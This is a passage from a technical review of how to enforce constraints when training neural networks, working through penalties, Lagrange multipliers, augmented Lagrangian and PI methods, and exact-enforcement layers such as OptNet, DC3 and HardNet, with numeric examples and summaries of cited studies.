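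More recent results largely support this. *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (2025) took the weights that specialised optimisers had produced and trained new networks with those weights fixed. The new networks were competitive, although their results varied widely at one learning rate. This suggests that continual adjustment may be unnecessary once suitable weights are known, but the specialised optimiser still has to run first to find them.

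Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025), in *AutoScale*, looked for ways to identify good weights without a full search. They found that weights that performed well tended to give the tasks gradients of similar size. Their method measures this and related quantities in a first phase, then uses them to choose weights for an ordinary weighted sum. It performed consistently well across several datasets. The finding supports balancing gradients when learning several tasks, but high average performance is a different goal from keeping one quantity within a limit.

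### What the rules optimise

Most of these rules are meant to equalise some training signal across the loss terms, such as the size of the losses, the length of the gradients or the rate of progress. When one network can bring every term to zero, as is true in principle of the nine equations in von Bargen and colleagues' comparison, the choice of signal affects only how well training goes. When a constraint reduces accuracy, the rules can lead to different compromises between accuracy and constraint satisfaction.

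Some weighting rules are equivalent to minimising a different function of the losses. Dividing each loss by its current value is equivalent to minimising the sum of their logarithms, as in the noise method. *Overcoming the Limits of Finite Difference Method* also tests the opposite rule, which makes each weight proportional to the current loss, apart from an extra factor for the equation term. Without that factor, the rule minimises the sum of the squared losses. The table shows where several rules settle in the two-number example.

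| Rule | Violation at the end |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.33 |
| SoftAdapt | 0.33 |
| Divide by initial loss, starting from (0, 0) | 0.38 |
| Divide by initial loss, starting from (3, 3) | 0.67 |
| Weight proportional to current loss | 0.39 |
| Divide by current loss | 0 or 1 |

SoftAdapt ends at the same point as equal weights because its weights become equal once the losses stop changing. It changes only the path of training, so the final compromise still depends on the units of each term. The table omits gradient balancing because that method can stop at any compromise on the Pareto front, as an earlier section showed. If the violation must be no more than 0.01, none of these rules is designed to reach that value. Only gradient balancing can meet the limit, but it may also stop at a point where the constraint is completely ignored.

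### Which score selects the weight

A search also needs a score for comparing the trained networks. The total loss is unsuitable because it contains the weight under test. In the two-number example, the minimum total loss is λ/(1+2λ), which is 0.0098 for λ = 0.01 and 0.4975 for λ = 100. Choosing the lowest loss would therefore select the smallest weight, which leaves a violation of 0.98.

Choosing the weight by prediction error alone has a similar bias when the constraint reduces accuracy. In Ramirez and colleagues' two-class experiment, which requires an average probability of at least 70% for class 0, a network trained without a penalty reached 99.75% accuracy with an average probability of 50%. With a weight of c = 2.15, the average probability rose to 75%, but accuracy fell to 74%. Choosing by accuracy would therefore lead to a weight that has almost no effect. Choosing by violation alone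 could lead to c = 100, which also meets the requirement but gives only 50% accuracy, no better than guessing.

Engineers can avoid both mistakes by using validation data to discard every network that misses the constraint level and then choose the most accurate of the rest. In this sweep, that would select c = 2.15. The constraint level then affects the choice of weight, even though it is not used in training. Combining accuracy and violation into a single validation score would require choosing another weight.

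If a report gives only accuracy, readers cannot tell whether the engineer relaxed the requirement. Ramirez and colleagues warn that lowering a penalty weight to gain accuracy "passes for hyperparameter tuning". In their digit experiment, training accuracy was 100.00% at densities of both 54.2% and 39.0%, so it could not be used to distinguish the two. They also argue that an unnecessarily sparse network performs worse, but in this experiment the network with a density of 25.3% was only 0.02 percentage points less accurate than the final one.

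The true error of a PINN is usually unknown outside benchmark problems, and even on benchmarks, the choice of error measure can determine which weighting rule performs best. *A Systematic Benchmark of Physics-Informed Neural Network Architectures* (2026) compared two adaptive rules on equations for the movement of charged particles. One set the weights from the neural tangent kernel, and the other, called BRDR, set them based on how quickly the violations shrank.

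The kernel rule had a root-mean-square error 3% to 19% lower than BRDR's on the three predicted quantities, but BRDR had a lower mean absolute error on the two concentrations. The measures disagree because squaring gives more weight to large errors, which the kernel rule was better at reducing, especially near the electrodes. The kernel rule took about 3.2 hours longer per run. An engineer might accept the longer run to get accurate values at the electrodes, but would have little reason to if they only needed a good average concentration.

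## Can training find the right weight from a stated limit?

A single training run can often find a suitable weight if the engineer specifies the constraint limit and the training algorithm adjusts the weight according to the violation. The weight then acts as a Lagrange multiplier. This method enforces the constraint during training but does not guarantee that predictions will satisfy it, and the multiplier can oscillate as it approaches the right value.

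### The Lagrangian method

In the two-number example, the constraint level is 4, and the loss becomes

(y₁−3)² + (y₂−2)² + μ(y₁+y₂−4)

where μ (mu) is the multiplier, which usually starts at zero. Training alternates between two moves. Gradient descent lowers this loss by changing y₁ and y₂, or the parameters in the case of a network. The procedure then adds the violation, multiplied by a step size, to μ. The violation is also the slope of the loss with respect to μ, so the multiplier climbs the same loss that the parameters descend.

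If gradient descent reaches the minimum before each update of the multiplier μ, the numbers add up to 5 − μ and the violation is 1 − μ. With a step size of 0.5, μ goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and the violation halves with each update. μ approaches 1, the correct value from an earlier section, without anyone having to calculate it.

For a limit such as an average probability P of at least 70%, the extra term is μ(0.7 − P), where the multiplier μ cannot fall below zero because a negative value would reward violations. With a step size of 1, a P of 54% raises μ by 0.16 and a P of 75% lowers it by 0.05. If P stays well above 70%, μ falls to zero and training minimizes only the error.

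A fixed weight is the special case with a step size of zero, as Ramirez and colleagues point out. The multiplier then keeps its starting value however large the violation is. With any positive step size, training can settle only where the network meets the limit, and where μ is zero if there is slack. A poor step size can make training slow or unstable, but unlike a poor penalty weight, it doesn't change the target solution.

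### The augmented Lagrangian

The augmented Lagrangian adds the squared penalty λ(y₁+y₂−4)² to the same loss. The violation at the minimum is then (1−μ)/(1+2λ). After each minimisation, the procedure raises μ by 2λ times the violation, which is exactly the pull the penalty exerted at that minimum. The multiplier then supplies this pull without requiring a violation, as the penalty did.

The table shows three rounds with λ = 10. The last column gives the condition number that a squared penalty without a multiplier would have at the same violation.

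| Round | Multiplier μ | Violation | Condition number | Condition number, penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/21 | 21 | 21 |
| 2 | 20/21 | 1/441 | 21 | 441 |
| 3 | 440/441 | 1/9,261 | 21 | 9,261 |

The condition number stays at 21 because the multiplier term is linear here and adds no curvature. With the earlier learning rate of 1/42, gradient descent needs about 95 steps to settle in the flat direction, and each later round needs only one more step. With the penalty alone, it would need about 2,000 steps to reach a violation of 1/441.

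This example would also work without the squared penalty, because the error is already convex. A network's loss is not convex, so the wanted solution may be a maximum of the Lagrangian in some direction even with the right multiplier, as in the cosine counterexample. The penalty adds the missing curvature. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) restates the classical result that, under standard regularity conditions, every strict local solution becomes a local minimum of the augmented Lagrangian once the penalty weight exceeds some threshold. The threshold depends on the solution, so nobody knows it in advance.

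### Multipliers and fixed weights on the same grid

Ramirez and colleagues compared the plain Lagrangian method with fixed weights on their requirement that class 0 have an average probability of at least 70%. The model was a linear classifier trained on 400 points, half from each class. They tried each of 20 values from 0 to 100 both as a fixed weight and as a step size for the multiplier. The table gives some of the results after 10,000 steps, with accuracy measured on the training data.

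| Value | Probability, fixed weight | Accuracy, fixed weight | Probability, multiplier | Accuracy, multiplier | Final multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.0% | 99.75% | 59.6% | 96.25% | 1.63 |
| 0.00215 | 50.0% | 99.75% | 69.96% | 84.25% | 1.86 |
| 1 | 54.2% | 99.50% | 70.0% | 84.25% | 1.83 |
| 2.15 | 75.0% | 74.00% | 70.0% | 84.25% | 1.83 |
| 100 | 99.5% | 50.00% | 70.0% | 84.25% | 1.83 |

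Fifteen of the 20 step sizes brought the probability within one percentage point of the target, and no fixed weight did. The five that failed were the smallest, including zero, and the multiplier grew too slowly for them. Some successful runs ended just below the limit, the lowest at 69.93%, so an engineer who cannot tolerate a shortfall should state a slightly stricter limit.

The multiplier gave 84% accuracy. The nearest fixed weight gave 74%, because it pushed the probability five points past the target. The experiment shows that a usable step size is much easier to find than a usable weight, at least for a very small model. It doesn't prove that fixed weights fail on this task, because a weight between 1 and 2.15 might still work, as Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge. The obvious one to try is 1.83, where the multiplier settled.

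The multiplier increased the median running time by 5.2%, from 5.40 to 5.68 seconds, which is about as much as the times varied between runs. In a sparsity experiment, the increase was 1.6%, from 8.17 to 8.30 minutes. Both increases are trivial compared with the time taken by a search like the seven-run one for the sparsity weight.

### Oscillation and damping

A multiplier is a running total of past violations, so it keeps rising until the violation is gone, even if the multiplier is already too large. The next table shows this in the two-number example, starting from (3, 2). Each step updates the multiplier with a step size of 1, then takes one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1. The last two columns show the results with the damping described below.

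| Step | Multiplier | Sum minus 4 | Multiplier, damped | Sum minus 4, damped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 2.41 | −0.18 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 1.84 | −0.48 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 0.90 | −0.35 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.37 | −0.02 | 1 | 0.11 |

Without damping, the multiplier climbs to 2.41 and drives the sum well below 4 before falling back. Platt and Barr described such oscillations in 1987. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) restates their analysis, in which the parameters behave like a mass on a spring and the curvature of the loss and constraints acts as friction. The two-number loss is curved in every direction, so the oscillations die out.

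The oscillations may not die out if the loss is flat. In the earlier problem of minimising −x subject to x ≤ 1, the Lagrangian equals (x−1)(μ−1) − 1, which has no curvature in x. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) uses a problem of this form to show that simultaneous updates spiral away from the solution. With both step sizes at 0.1, the distance of x and μ from their correct values doubles about every 140 steps until x reaches the edge of its range. The average over all steps can still converge, but engineers deploy the last network, not the average.

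A common remedy from control engineering, proportional–integral (PI) control, adds a second term to each multiplier update, equal to a damping coefficient ω (omega) times the change in the violation since the previous step. While the violation is shrinking, this term is negative and slows the multiplier's rise. The damped columns use ω = 4, which happens to suit this example perfectly.

Ordinary momentum, which carries over part of earlier updates, is a poor substitute for a PI rule. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, tuned several update rules by grid search and tested them on a classifier with a separate constraint for each training example. Only their PI rule reached the correct multipliers. Every rule gave perfect training accuracy, so the failures could not have been detected from accuracy alone.

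Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien later proved that PI control is closely related to the augmented Lagrangian. With equality constraints, matching starting values and ω = 2λ, the two methods produce the same sequence of parameter values. With inequality constraints the paths differ, but the stable resting points are the same. PI control therefore has the same local convergence guarantees as the older method, and the same drawback. A larger ω damps more strongly and makes more solutions reachable, but it worsens the conditioning. In the two-number example, ω = 10 makes training diverge at the same learning rate, so the engineer may have to tune ω even though they no longer have to search for a weight.

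The equivalence holds only if training updates the multiplier after every gradient step. PI control changes the multiplier but adds no curvature to the loss, so it loses its guarantees if training takes several steps between multiplier updates or uses a quasi-Newton method. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian in those cases. This advice matters most for PINNs, where quasi-Newton methods gave some of the largest gains.

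### The PINN version

Basir and Senocak (2021), in *Physics and Equality Constrained Artificial Neural Networks*, applied the augmented Lagrangian to PINNs under the name PECANN. The network minimises the violation of the equation, plus the error on any noisy measurements, subject to the boundary and initial conditions. Each boundary point has its own multiplier. If training puts too much weight on the constraints, the network may satisfy them with a trivial function that doesn't solve the equation, so the procedure increases that weight only when their violation has not fallen enough. They report errors orders of magnitude smaller than those of PINNs at the time.

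Their constraints measure the distance between the prediction and the required value, which is never negative, so the multipliers can rise but never fall. If the distance is a squared mismatch, each multiplier acts as a growing penalty weight for one point, and it cannot settle at a finite value if meeting the condition raises the rest of the loss. This matters little for a known equation with exact boundary values, because one solution satisfies both the equation and the boundary values.

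Hu, Basir and Senocak (2025), in *Conditionally adaptive augmented Lagrangian method for physics-informed learning*, used one multiplier for each type of constraint instead of one for each point, which saves memory and lets training use small random batches of points. Each constraint also has its own penalty weight. A common textbook schedule doubles a single shared weight at every pass through the data, so a weight that starts at 1 reaches the usual cap of 10,000 after 14 passes, even if the network has not had time to adjust. The new method updates the multipliers and weights only when the loss has almost stopped falling. It was competitive with established methods on several difficult problems, including rapidly oscillating solutions of the Helmholtz equation.

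### Noisy estimates of the violation

Large networks usually train on mini-batches, small random samples of the data, so the multiplier responds to an estimate of the violation. If individual probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.4 and each batch contains 64 examples, the estimated average has a standard error of 0.05. A network exactly at 70% will then often appear to be at 65% or 75%. These errors tend to cancel over many batches. A smaller step size reduces their effect on the multiplier but slows the response to real violations.

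Sohrabi and colleagues smooth the damping term with a moving average of the violation. They also warn against resetting the multiplier to zero as soon as the network appears to meet the limit. Resetting prevents overshoot when the violation is measured exactly, but a single mini-batch can appear to meet the limit when the network does not, and the reset then erases a multiplier that is still needed to enforce the constraint.

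Ramirez and colleagues reply that a penalised loss is just as noisy. This is only a partial answer, because noise doesn't change a fixed weight. They concede that noisy multipliers fluctuate instead of settling, and list this among the problems that still keep constrained training from being routine.

### Limits that no network can meet

Suppose two scales disagree, and the engineer requires the two numbers to add up to both 4 and 4.2. With equal step sizes, the sum settles at 4.1. One multiplier then rises indefinitely, by the same amount at every update, and the other falls at the same rate. Ramirez and colleagues suggest using such a runaway multiplier as a diagnostic, since it often means that the network cannot satisfy the constraint, a problem that a fixed weight would not reveal.

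A growing multiplier does not prove that the constraint is unachievable. *AL-CoLe* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the augmented Lagrangian closes the duality gap even in non-convex problems. But it also notes that the best multiplier may exist only as a limit, so the multiplier could grow forever even then. Squaring the constraint in the two-number example has this effect.

With many limits, it may be unclear which one to relax. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) caps the forecasting error at each future time step, and the chosen network may have no parameters that meet every cap. The proposed answer is resilient constrained learning, which Hounie and co-workers introduced in 2023. It lets training loosen each limit by a slack u, with a penalty for the slack added to the loss. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers*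 (2026) uses a penalty of (β/2)u², for which the best slack is the multiplier divided by β. The constraints with the largest multipliers, which are the hardest to satisfy without raising the loss, therefore get the most slack.

In the two-number example, β = 20 gives a slack of 1/21, the same violation as a squared penalty with λ = 10. The two methods are equivalent because the slack that minimizes the objective always equals the violation, which makes the slack term a squared penalty. Relaxing limits this way turns a hard constraint back into a soft one, and someone still has to choose the penalty weight, β. The engineer does get a record of how far each limit moved.

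In *Constraint-Guided PINNs*, Rombouts, Van Baelen and Karsmakers start with a loose tolerance on the equation's violation, instead of a fixed limit, and reduce it by 10% whenever the network satisfies 95% of the constraints. The engineer can use the tolerance at which progress stops to estimate roughly what this network and training procedure can achieve. When a prediction violates a constraint, the method adds a corrective step 1.5 times as long as the step that reduces the error, so it needs no multipliers.

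### Constraints that hold only on the training data

A flexible network can memorise its training examples, so its violations may be smaller on them than on new data. Suppose a lender allows a gap of two percentage points in approval rates, and the gap is one point on the training data but three on new applications. The multiplier responds only to the training data, so it falls when it should rise.

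*Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018) proposes updating the network on one dataset and the multipliers on another. The second dataset influences the network only through a few multipliers, so the network has much less room to memorise it. The experiments compared this method with a baseline that updated both the network and the multipliers on the combined data, so that each method saw the same amount of data. A companion paper, *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018), reports that using separate datasets improves generalisation both in theory and in practice. However, it leaves the network fewer examples from which to learn its main task.

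Constraints can also hold on new data without a second dataset. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, trained a small network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Without constraints, reversing the recorded gender would have changed about 8% of its predictions on test data. They then gave every training example its own constraint and multiplier, and the predictions became insensitive to gender on more than 99% of the test data. They acknowledge that hiding gender from the network would have achieved the same in such a simple case, but the multipliers also showed for which examples the constraint was hardest to satisfy. Non-white people, people born outside the United States and married people were over-represented among the 20% of examples with the largest multipliers.

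### What the theory guarantees

Chamon and Ribeiro also give conditions under which constraints should hold on new data. They count training as successful if the error is within ε of the best achievable, every limit on an average holds to within ε, and every limit on individual inputs holds for all but a fraction ε of inputs. Training must achieve this with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of training examples.

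Their first theorem shows that the required number of examples grows at the same rate with constraints as without them. It is proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε², where d measures the flexibility of the network, so halving ε takes four times as many examples. But the theorem assumes an exact solution to the constrained problem on the training data, which is generally impossible to find for a neural network.

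A second theorem covers the Lagrangian version and adds an error of (1 + the sum of the multipliers) × M × ν. M limits how fast the losses change with the network's outputs, and ν measures how closely the network can approximate any function in a larger, convex class. With M = 1, ν = 0.01 and multipliers that sum to 1.83, the extra error is about 0.03. Strict requirements have large multipliers, so keeping this error small requires a network that can approximate the larger class more closely.

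The theorem requires the losses to be convex in the network's outputs, but not in its parameters, and the network must be able to meet slightly stricter limits than the stated ones. For the training algorithm, Chamon and Ribeiro also assume that each round brings the Lagrangian close to its global minimum before the multipliers change. They acknowledge that the guarantee no longer holds if training simply alternates between parameter and multiplier updates, as they and most others do in practice. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* removes the convexity requirement under the conditions described earlier, but its approach still requires balancing the amount of data, the flexibility of the network and the difficulty of the requirements.

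Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, also point out that methods of this kind can converge to the right loss while the network at any given step violates the constraints. They trained a two-layer network to predict reoffending, with limits on how much its predictions could change with gender or race. After accuracy had settled, the network violated at least one limit in 85% of the iterations they plotted, so stopping at an arbitrary point would probably have given one that violated a limit.

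Earlier theory avoided this by saving many networks and choosing one at random for each prediction. That is impractical for large networks, and it would make a defendant's risk score depend partly on chance. Elenter and colleagues bound the violation of any single network that minimises the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers. The bound is proportional to the square root of ν, so other things being equal, a network that imitates the larger class four times as closely has half the bound. The proof requires convex losses, a candidate that meets the limits with room to spare, a strongly convex error, and constraints that are not redundant at the solution.

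In their experiment, the final network satisfied the constraints about as well as the random choice did, and the largest violation fell by up to a factor of ten as the network became more expressive. The bound omits the error from using finitely many training examples and covers only averages over the data, not individual predictions.

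## How can a constraint be enforced exactly, and what does that cost?

An engineer can guarantee a constraint by building it into the computation that produces the network's output. For simple constraints, such as bounds or a fixed total, this adds almost no computation. More complex constraints need an extra layer that corrects each output, which slows training and prediction and can block part of the gradient. Correcting every training step instead works for more kinds of constraint, but it doesn't guarantee that the network's predictions will satisfy them. In an early test on a deep network, this method failed to satisfy the constraints even on the training data.

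### Correcting every training step

The multipliers in the previous section approach the limit gradually. A more direct method corrects each training step so that the constraint holds immediately afterwards. In the two-number example, a gradient step from (0, 0) with a learning rate of 0.1 leads to (0.6, 0.4), whose sum is 3 short of the required 4. The method then moves to the nearest feasible point, (2.1, 1.9). The next gradient step leads to (2.28, 1.92), and the correction moves it to (2.18, 1.82). Every corrected point is feasible, and the sequence approaches the solution, (2.5, 1.5).

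In 2017, Márquez-Neila and colleagues tried this with a network that estimates the 3D positions of 17 joints from one photograph. They used 162,008 images of people walking, 80% for training and 20% for testing. Six constraints required the body to be symmetrical. The left upper arm, forearm, thigh and calf each had to match the length of the one on the right, the two shoulders had to be equally far from the spine, and so did the two hips.

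These constraints depend on the network's parameters in a complicated way, so no formula gives the nearest feasible parameters. At each step, the team replaced every constraint with a linear approximation that is accurate near the current parameters. They then took the step closest to the ordinary gradient step that satisfied these approximations. Finding it means solving a system of linear equations with one unknown per parameter, whose matrix is too large to store. They used a Krylov solver, which needs only the product of the matrix with one vector at a time. Software can compute these products with backward passes like those that give the gradient.

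Every image adds six constraints, so enforcing the constraints for all images at once would still have required too much computation. Each step instead used the constraints from either 128 random images or 16 images with large violations.

The team compared soft penalties with hard constraints, using plain gradient descent and Adam. They measured the average distance between predicted and true joints and the median constraint violation. Soft penalties with Adam gave the best results, closely followed by hard constraints with plain gradient descent. The hard methods did not satisfy the constraints perfectly, even on the training images. Soft penalties with Adam also worked with large penalty weights, which made the weight fairly easy to choose. With plain gradient descent, the soft method was very sensitive to the weight and the learning rate.

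The hard methods were also much slower. A step took 0.8 to 1.6 seconds with soft penalties, compared with 3 to 32 seconds with hard constraints and plain gradient descent, and 103 seconds with hard constraints and Adam. Adam also performed poorly with hard constraints, and the team suspected that its momentum interfered with the correction.

### Why the corrections undid one another

Each correction covered only the current batch of images, so the next step could undo it. Márquez-Neila and colleagues argue that geometry made this worse, because the linear versions of similar constraints can be nearly parallel and so meet far away.

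Suppose one constraint requires y₁ + y₂ = 4 and another requires y₁ + 1.01y₂ = 4.1. The point (2.5, 1.5) satisfies the first and misses the second by only 0.085. But the only point that satisfies both is (−6, 10), so a hard method moves the output there. With moderate penalties, the output would stay near (2.5, 1.5) and violate both constraints slightly. If the equations are linear approximations of curved constraints, the point (−6, 10) may not satisfy the real constraints, because the approximations are inaccurate so far from the starting point.

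The team reproduced the problem without a neural network. They looked for the point with a million coordinates that was as close as possible to a given point while being at a distance of 10 from each of 200 centres. They intended the 200 constraints to be very similar but slightly incompatible, and each step used a random 20 of them. Over 500 steps, a penalty with a weight of 100 gave much smaller and steadier violations than the hard method, whose updates sometimes worsened the violations of the 20 constraints they were meant to enforce. In a version with two variables, the hard method wandered erratically when it used a new pair of constraints at each step, though it would have reached the feasible point if it had used the same pair every time.

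The constraints in the large test may have been unintentionally impossible to satisfy. The centres had a variance of 0.01. If that applied to each of the million coordinates, two centres would typically be about 141 apart, and spheres of radius 10 around them could not meet.

The 2017 study is good evidence against linearising a small, changing subset of constraints at each step, but weak evidence against hard constraints in general, because none of its methods enforced them. It also tested only one small network on one activity, and the network probably learned from the labels much of what the symmetry constraints required. The multipliers in the previous section avoid part of the problem because each constraint keeps its multiplier from one step to the next, whereas the 2017 method calculated new multipliers at every step from the current subset alone.

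### When the constraint stays the same

Correcting each step is easier with one fixed constraint. Nayman and colleagues searched about 10²⁷ network designs for an accurate one whose estimated running time stayed below a limit. The limit applied to a relatively small number of variables that describe the design, and the network's weights stayed frozen during the search. Each Frank–Wolfe step moves part of the way from the current design towards another that also meets the limit. In a convex feasible set, every point between two feasible points is also feasible, so the search never breaks the limit.

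*Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Trust-Region Sequential Quadratic Programming* (2024) applies a method more closely related to the 2017 one to PINNs. It also linearises the constraints, but a trust region limits the length of each step, which should prevent jumps to distant intersections. Near a solution, sequential quadratic programming can converge as fast as Newton's method, while augmented Lagrangian methods converge more slowly. This textbook result assumes that the problem stays the same from step to step, so it would not have made the pose experiment succeed.

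A penalty can also come close to enforcing a separate constraint for every training example. *Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach* (2026) trains a network to classify handwritten digits while keeping its reconstruction error for each image below a limit. For all but one setting of a squared penalty, some setting of a linear penalty gave both higher accuracy and more satisfied constraints. In the exception, the squared penalty did little to enforce the constraints. A squared penalty pushes only weakly on an error just above the limit, whereas a linear one pushes equally hard until the error reaches the limit.

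### Building the constraint into the output

Methods that correct a network's parameters give the trained network no mechanism for enforcing the constraint on new inputs. *Learning to Price Electricity for Optimal Demand Response* (2026) contrasts these methods with layers that correct the outputs directly.

Many ordinary networks already contain simple functions that enforce a constraint exactly. A sigmoid function turns any raw number z into 1/(1+e⁻ᶻ), which lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying the result by 4 keeps the output between 0 and 4. A softmax function turns several raw numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, and multiplying the shares by 4 gives positive masses with the required total. In the two-number example, raw outputs that differ by 0.51 give (2.5, 1.5). Neither function can give a mass of exactly zero, because that would require an infinite raw output.

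A network can also use an equality constraint to compute one output from the others. In the earlier example, the network predicts only y₁ and computes y₂ as 4 − y₁. The error is then (y₁−3)² + (2−y₁)², which has its minimum at y₁ = 2.5, so ordinary gradient descent finds the constrained solution without a multiplier or penalty weight. The next section covers a climate model that computes some outputs this way.

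Which output should be computed from the constraint can depend on the input. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2025) gives the example x·y₁ + (x−1)·y₂ = 1, where x is the network's input. At x = 1, the constraint fixes y₁ at 1 and leaves y₂ free, so a network that always predicts y₁ and computes y₂ has to divide by zero. At x = 0, the constraint fixes y₂ at −1 and leaves y₁ free, so a network that always predicts y₂ and computes y₁ fails in the same way.

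Multiplying a PINN's output by a function that is zero on the boundary, as in an earlier section, also works for non-zero boundary values if the prediction includes a term that matches them. For a rod of length 1 with end temperatures a and b, the prediction can be

u(x) = a(1−x) + bx + x(1−x)N(x)

where N is the network. The last term is zero at both ends, so the end temperatures are correct for any N. The equation usually remains a penalty, and it becomes more complicated, because the second derivative of u is x(1−x)N″ + 2(1−2x)N′ − 2N. On a domain with an irregular shape, finding a suitable factor can be difficult.

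### Projecting the output

A projection layer replaces the network's raw output f with the nearest feasible point. For a single linear equality a·y = b, the nearest point has a simple formula. The Lagrangian for the problem is ½|y−f|² + μ(a·y−b), and setting its gradient to zero gives y = f − μa. The correction therefore moves straight towards the constraint, at a right angle to it. Substituting this y into the constraint gives μ = (a·f−b)/(a·a), so

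y = f − a(a·f−b)/(a·a)

For the constraint y₁ + y₂ = 4, a is (1, 1) and b is 4. The raw output (3, 2) violates the constraint by 1, and a·a is 2, so the layer subtracts half the violation from each number and returns (2.5, 1.5). For an inequality such as y₁ + y₂ ≤ 4, the layer replaces a·f − b with max(0, a·f − b), which leaves feasible outputs unchanged.

Training needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the raw output, because the network's weights determine that output. The layer removes the part of any small change in the raw output that would alter the total, and backpropagation applies the same operation to the gradient. Suppose the total must be 4 and the raw output is (4, 2), so the layer returns (3, 1). If the target is (3, 2), the gradient of the squared error at the corrected output is (0, −2). Subtracting the mean of its components, −1, from each gives (1, −1). A step with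 a learning rate of 0.1 moves the raw output to (3.9, 2.1) and the corrected output to (2.9, 1.1), which reduces the squared error from 1 to 0.82.

The raw total stays at 6 because no gradient pushes the raw output towards the constraint. This does no harm here, since the layer removes the excess. At the corrected output (2.5, 1.5), the gradient is (−1, −1). The subtraction reduces it to zero, so training stops at the constrained solution.

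### Layers that solve an optimisation problem

With several inequalities, the nearest feasible point usually has no formula, because we can't tell in advance which constraints will affect the answer. *OptNet* (Amos and Kolter, 2017) puts a solver inside the network, as a layer that solves a quadratic program. Such a program minimises a quadratic function subject to linear constraints, so it can also find the nearest feasible point when the constraints are linear.

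The layer can compute gradients from the optimality conditions that the solution satisfies, without passing them back through every iteration of the solver. These conditions must still hold after a small change to the raw output. In the equality example, they are y − f + μa = 0 and a·y = b, so a small change df in the raw output causes changes dy and dμ that satisfy dy + a·dμ = df and a·dy = 0. Solving these linear equations gives the same gradient as before. The solver has already done most of the computation needed to solve them, so the backward pass adds almost no computation.

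The solver's running time grows with the cube of the number of variables or constraints, while an ordinary layer's grows with the square of its size. Amos and Kolter's solver handled a batch of 128 problems, each with 100 variables and 100 inequalities, in 0.18 seconds on a graphics processor. Gurobi, a commercial solver, took 4.7 seconds on an ordinary processor. Amos and Kolter put the practical limit at just under 1,000 variables, and far fewer for real-time use. *Efficient differentiable quadratic programming layers* (2021) puts it at about 100 and proposes a layer based on a faster iterative method for larger problems.

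### Completion and correction

*DC3* (Donti, Rolnick and Kolter, 2021) avoids a full solver. Its network predicts some of the outputs and computes the rest from the equality constraints. If the equations have no explicit solution, an iterative solver such as Newton's method finds one, and the gradient comes from differentiating the equations. DC3 then takes a few gradient steps to reduce any inequality violations, adjusting the computed outputs at each step so that the equalities still hold.

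The test problems were quadratic programs with 100 variables, 50 equality constraints and 50 inequality constraints. A lower objective value is better only if the output satisfies all the constraints.

| Method | Objective | Largest equality violation | Largest inequality violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | −15.05 | 0 | 0 |
| DC3 | −13.46 | 0 | 0 |
| DC3, correction only after training | −1.39 | 0 | 0.02 |
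| DC3 without a penalty in the loss | −21.84 | 0 | 23.83 |
| Penalty alone | −12.57 | 0.35 | 0 |

DC3 still needs a penalty because it makes only ten correction steps. Without one, training pushes the raw output so far outside the limits that ten steps can't bring it back. The user must therefore still choose penalty weights, although the completion step satisfies the equalities whatever the weights are.

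The solver was also faster than DC3 if it could run every test problem in parallel, taking 0.002 seconds against DC3's 0.017. DC3 is more useful when the solver is slow. In a test of choosing how much power each generator on a 57-node electricity grid should produce, DC3 took 0.089 seconds and the solver took 0.949. Across 97 of the 100 test cases, DC3's generation costs averaged 0.22% above the solver's. In the other three, DC3 slightly violated the constraints, which made its costs lower than the true optimum.

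### HardNet

Min and Azizan found a formula that enforces many linear inequalities at once, even if they change with the input. Write the constraints as l ≤ Ay ≤ u, where each row of the matrix A describes one limited quantity, and l and u are its lower and upper limits. The corrected output is

y = f + A⁺[max(0, l−Af) − max(0, Af−u)]

where A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹. The bracket contains the change needed in each limited quantity, and A⁺ converts these changes into changes in the outputs. The formula moves every violated quantity exactly to its limit and leaves all the others at their current values.

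HardNet's output is feasible but not always the feasible point nearest the raw output. Suppose the limits are y₁ + y₂ ≤ 4 and y₁ ≤ 3.5. The raw output (3, 2) violates only the first, so HardNet keeps y₁ at 3 and returns (3, 1) instead of the nearest feasible point, (2.5, 1.5). Training can still reach (2.5, 1.5) by changing the raw output to (2.5, 2), so the loss of accuracy is not permanent.

HardNet's formula requires that a feasible output exists for every input and that the rows of A are linearly independent, so there can't be more rows than outputs. This limit can rule out simple problems. For example, requiring the two masses to total 4 and capping each at 3 gives three rows for two outputs. *CAffNet* removes the limit by splitting the constraints into smaller groups and training a second network alongside the first. *Understanding Data Influence in Transportation Networks* (2026) uses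 HardNet for traffic models in which flows must balance and stay within each link's capacity.

Min and Azizan also prove that HardNet does not reduce what a network can represent. If the target function satisfies the constraints, HardNet's correction multiplies a plain network's error at a given input by at most 1 + 2κ, where κ is the condition number of A. So if a plain network can approximate the target as closely as desired, the corrected one can too.

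For a single constraint, κ is 1, so the factor is at most 3. For the nearly parallel constraints y₁ + y₂ and y₁ + 1.01y₂, κ is about 402 and the factor is about 805. The guarantee still holds, but the plain network has to be far more accurate to offset the larger factor. The guarantee also covers only the existence of good parameters, which training may not find.

### A test where the limits replace missing data

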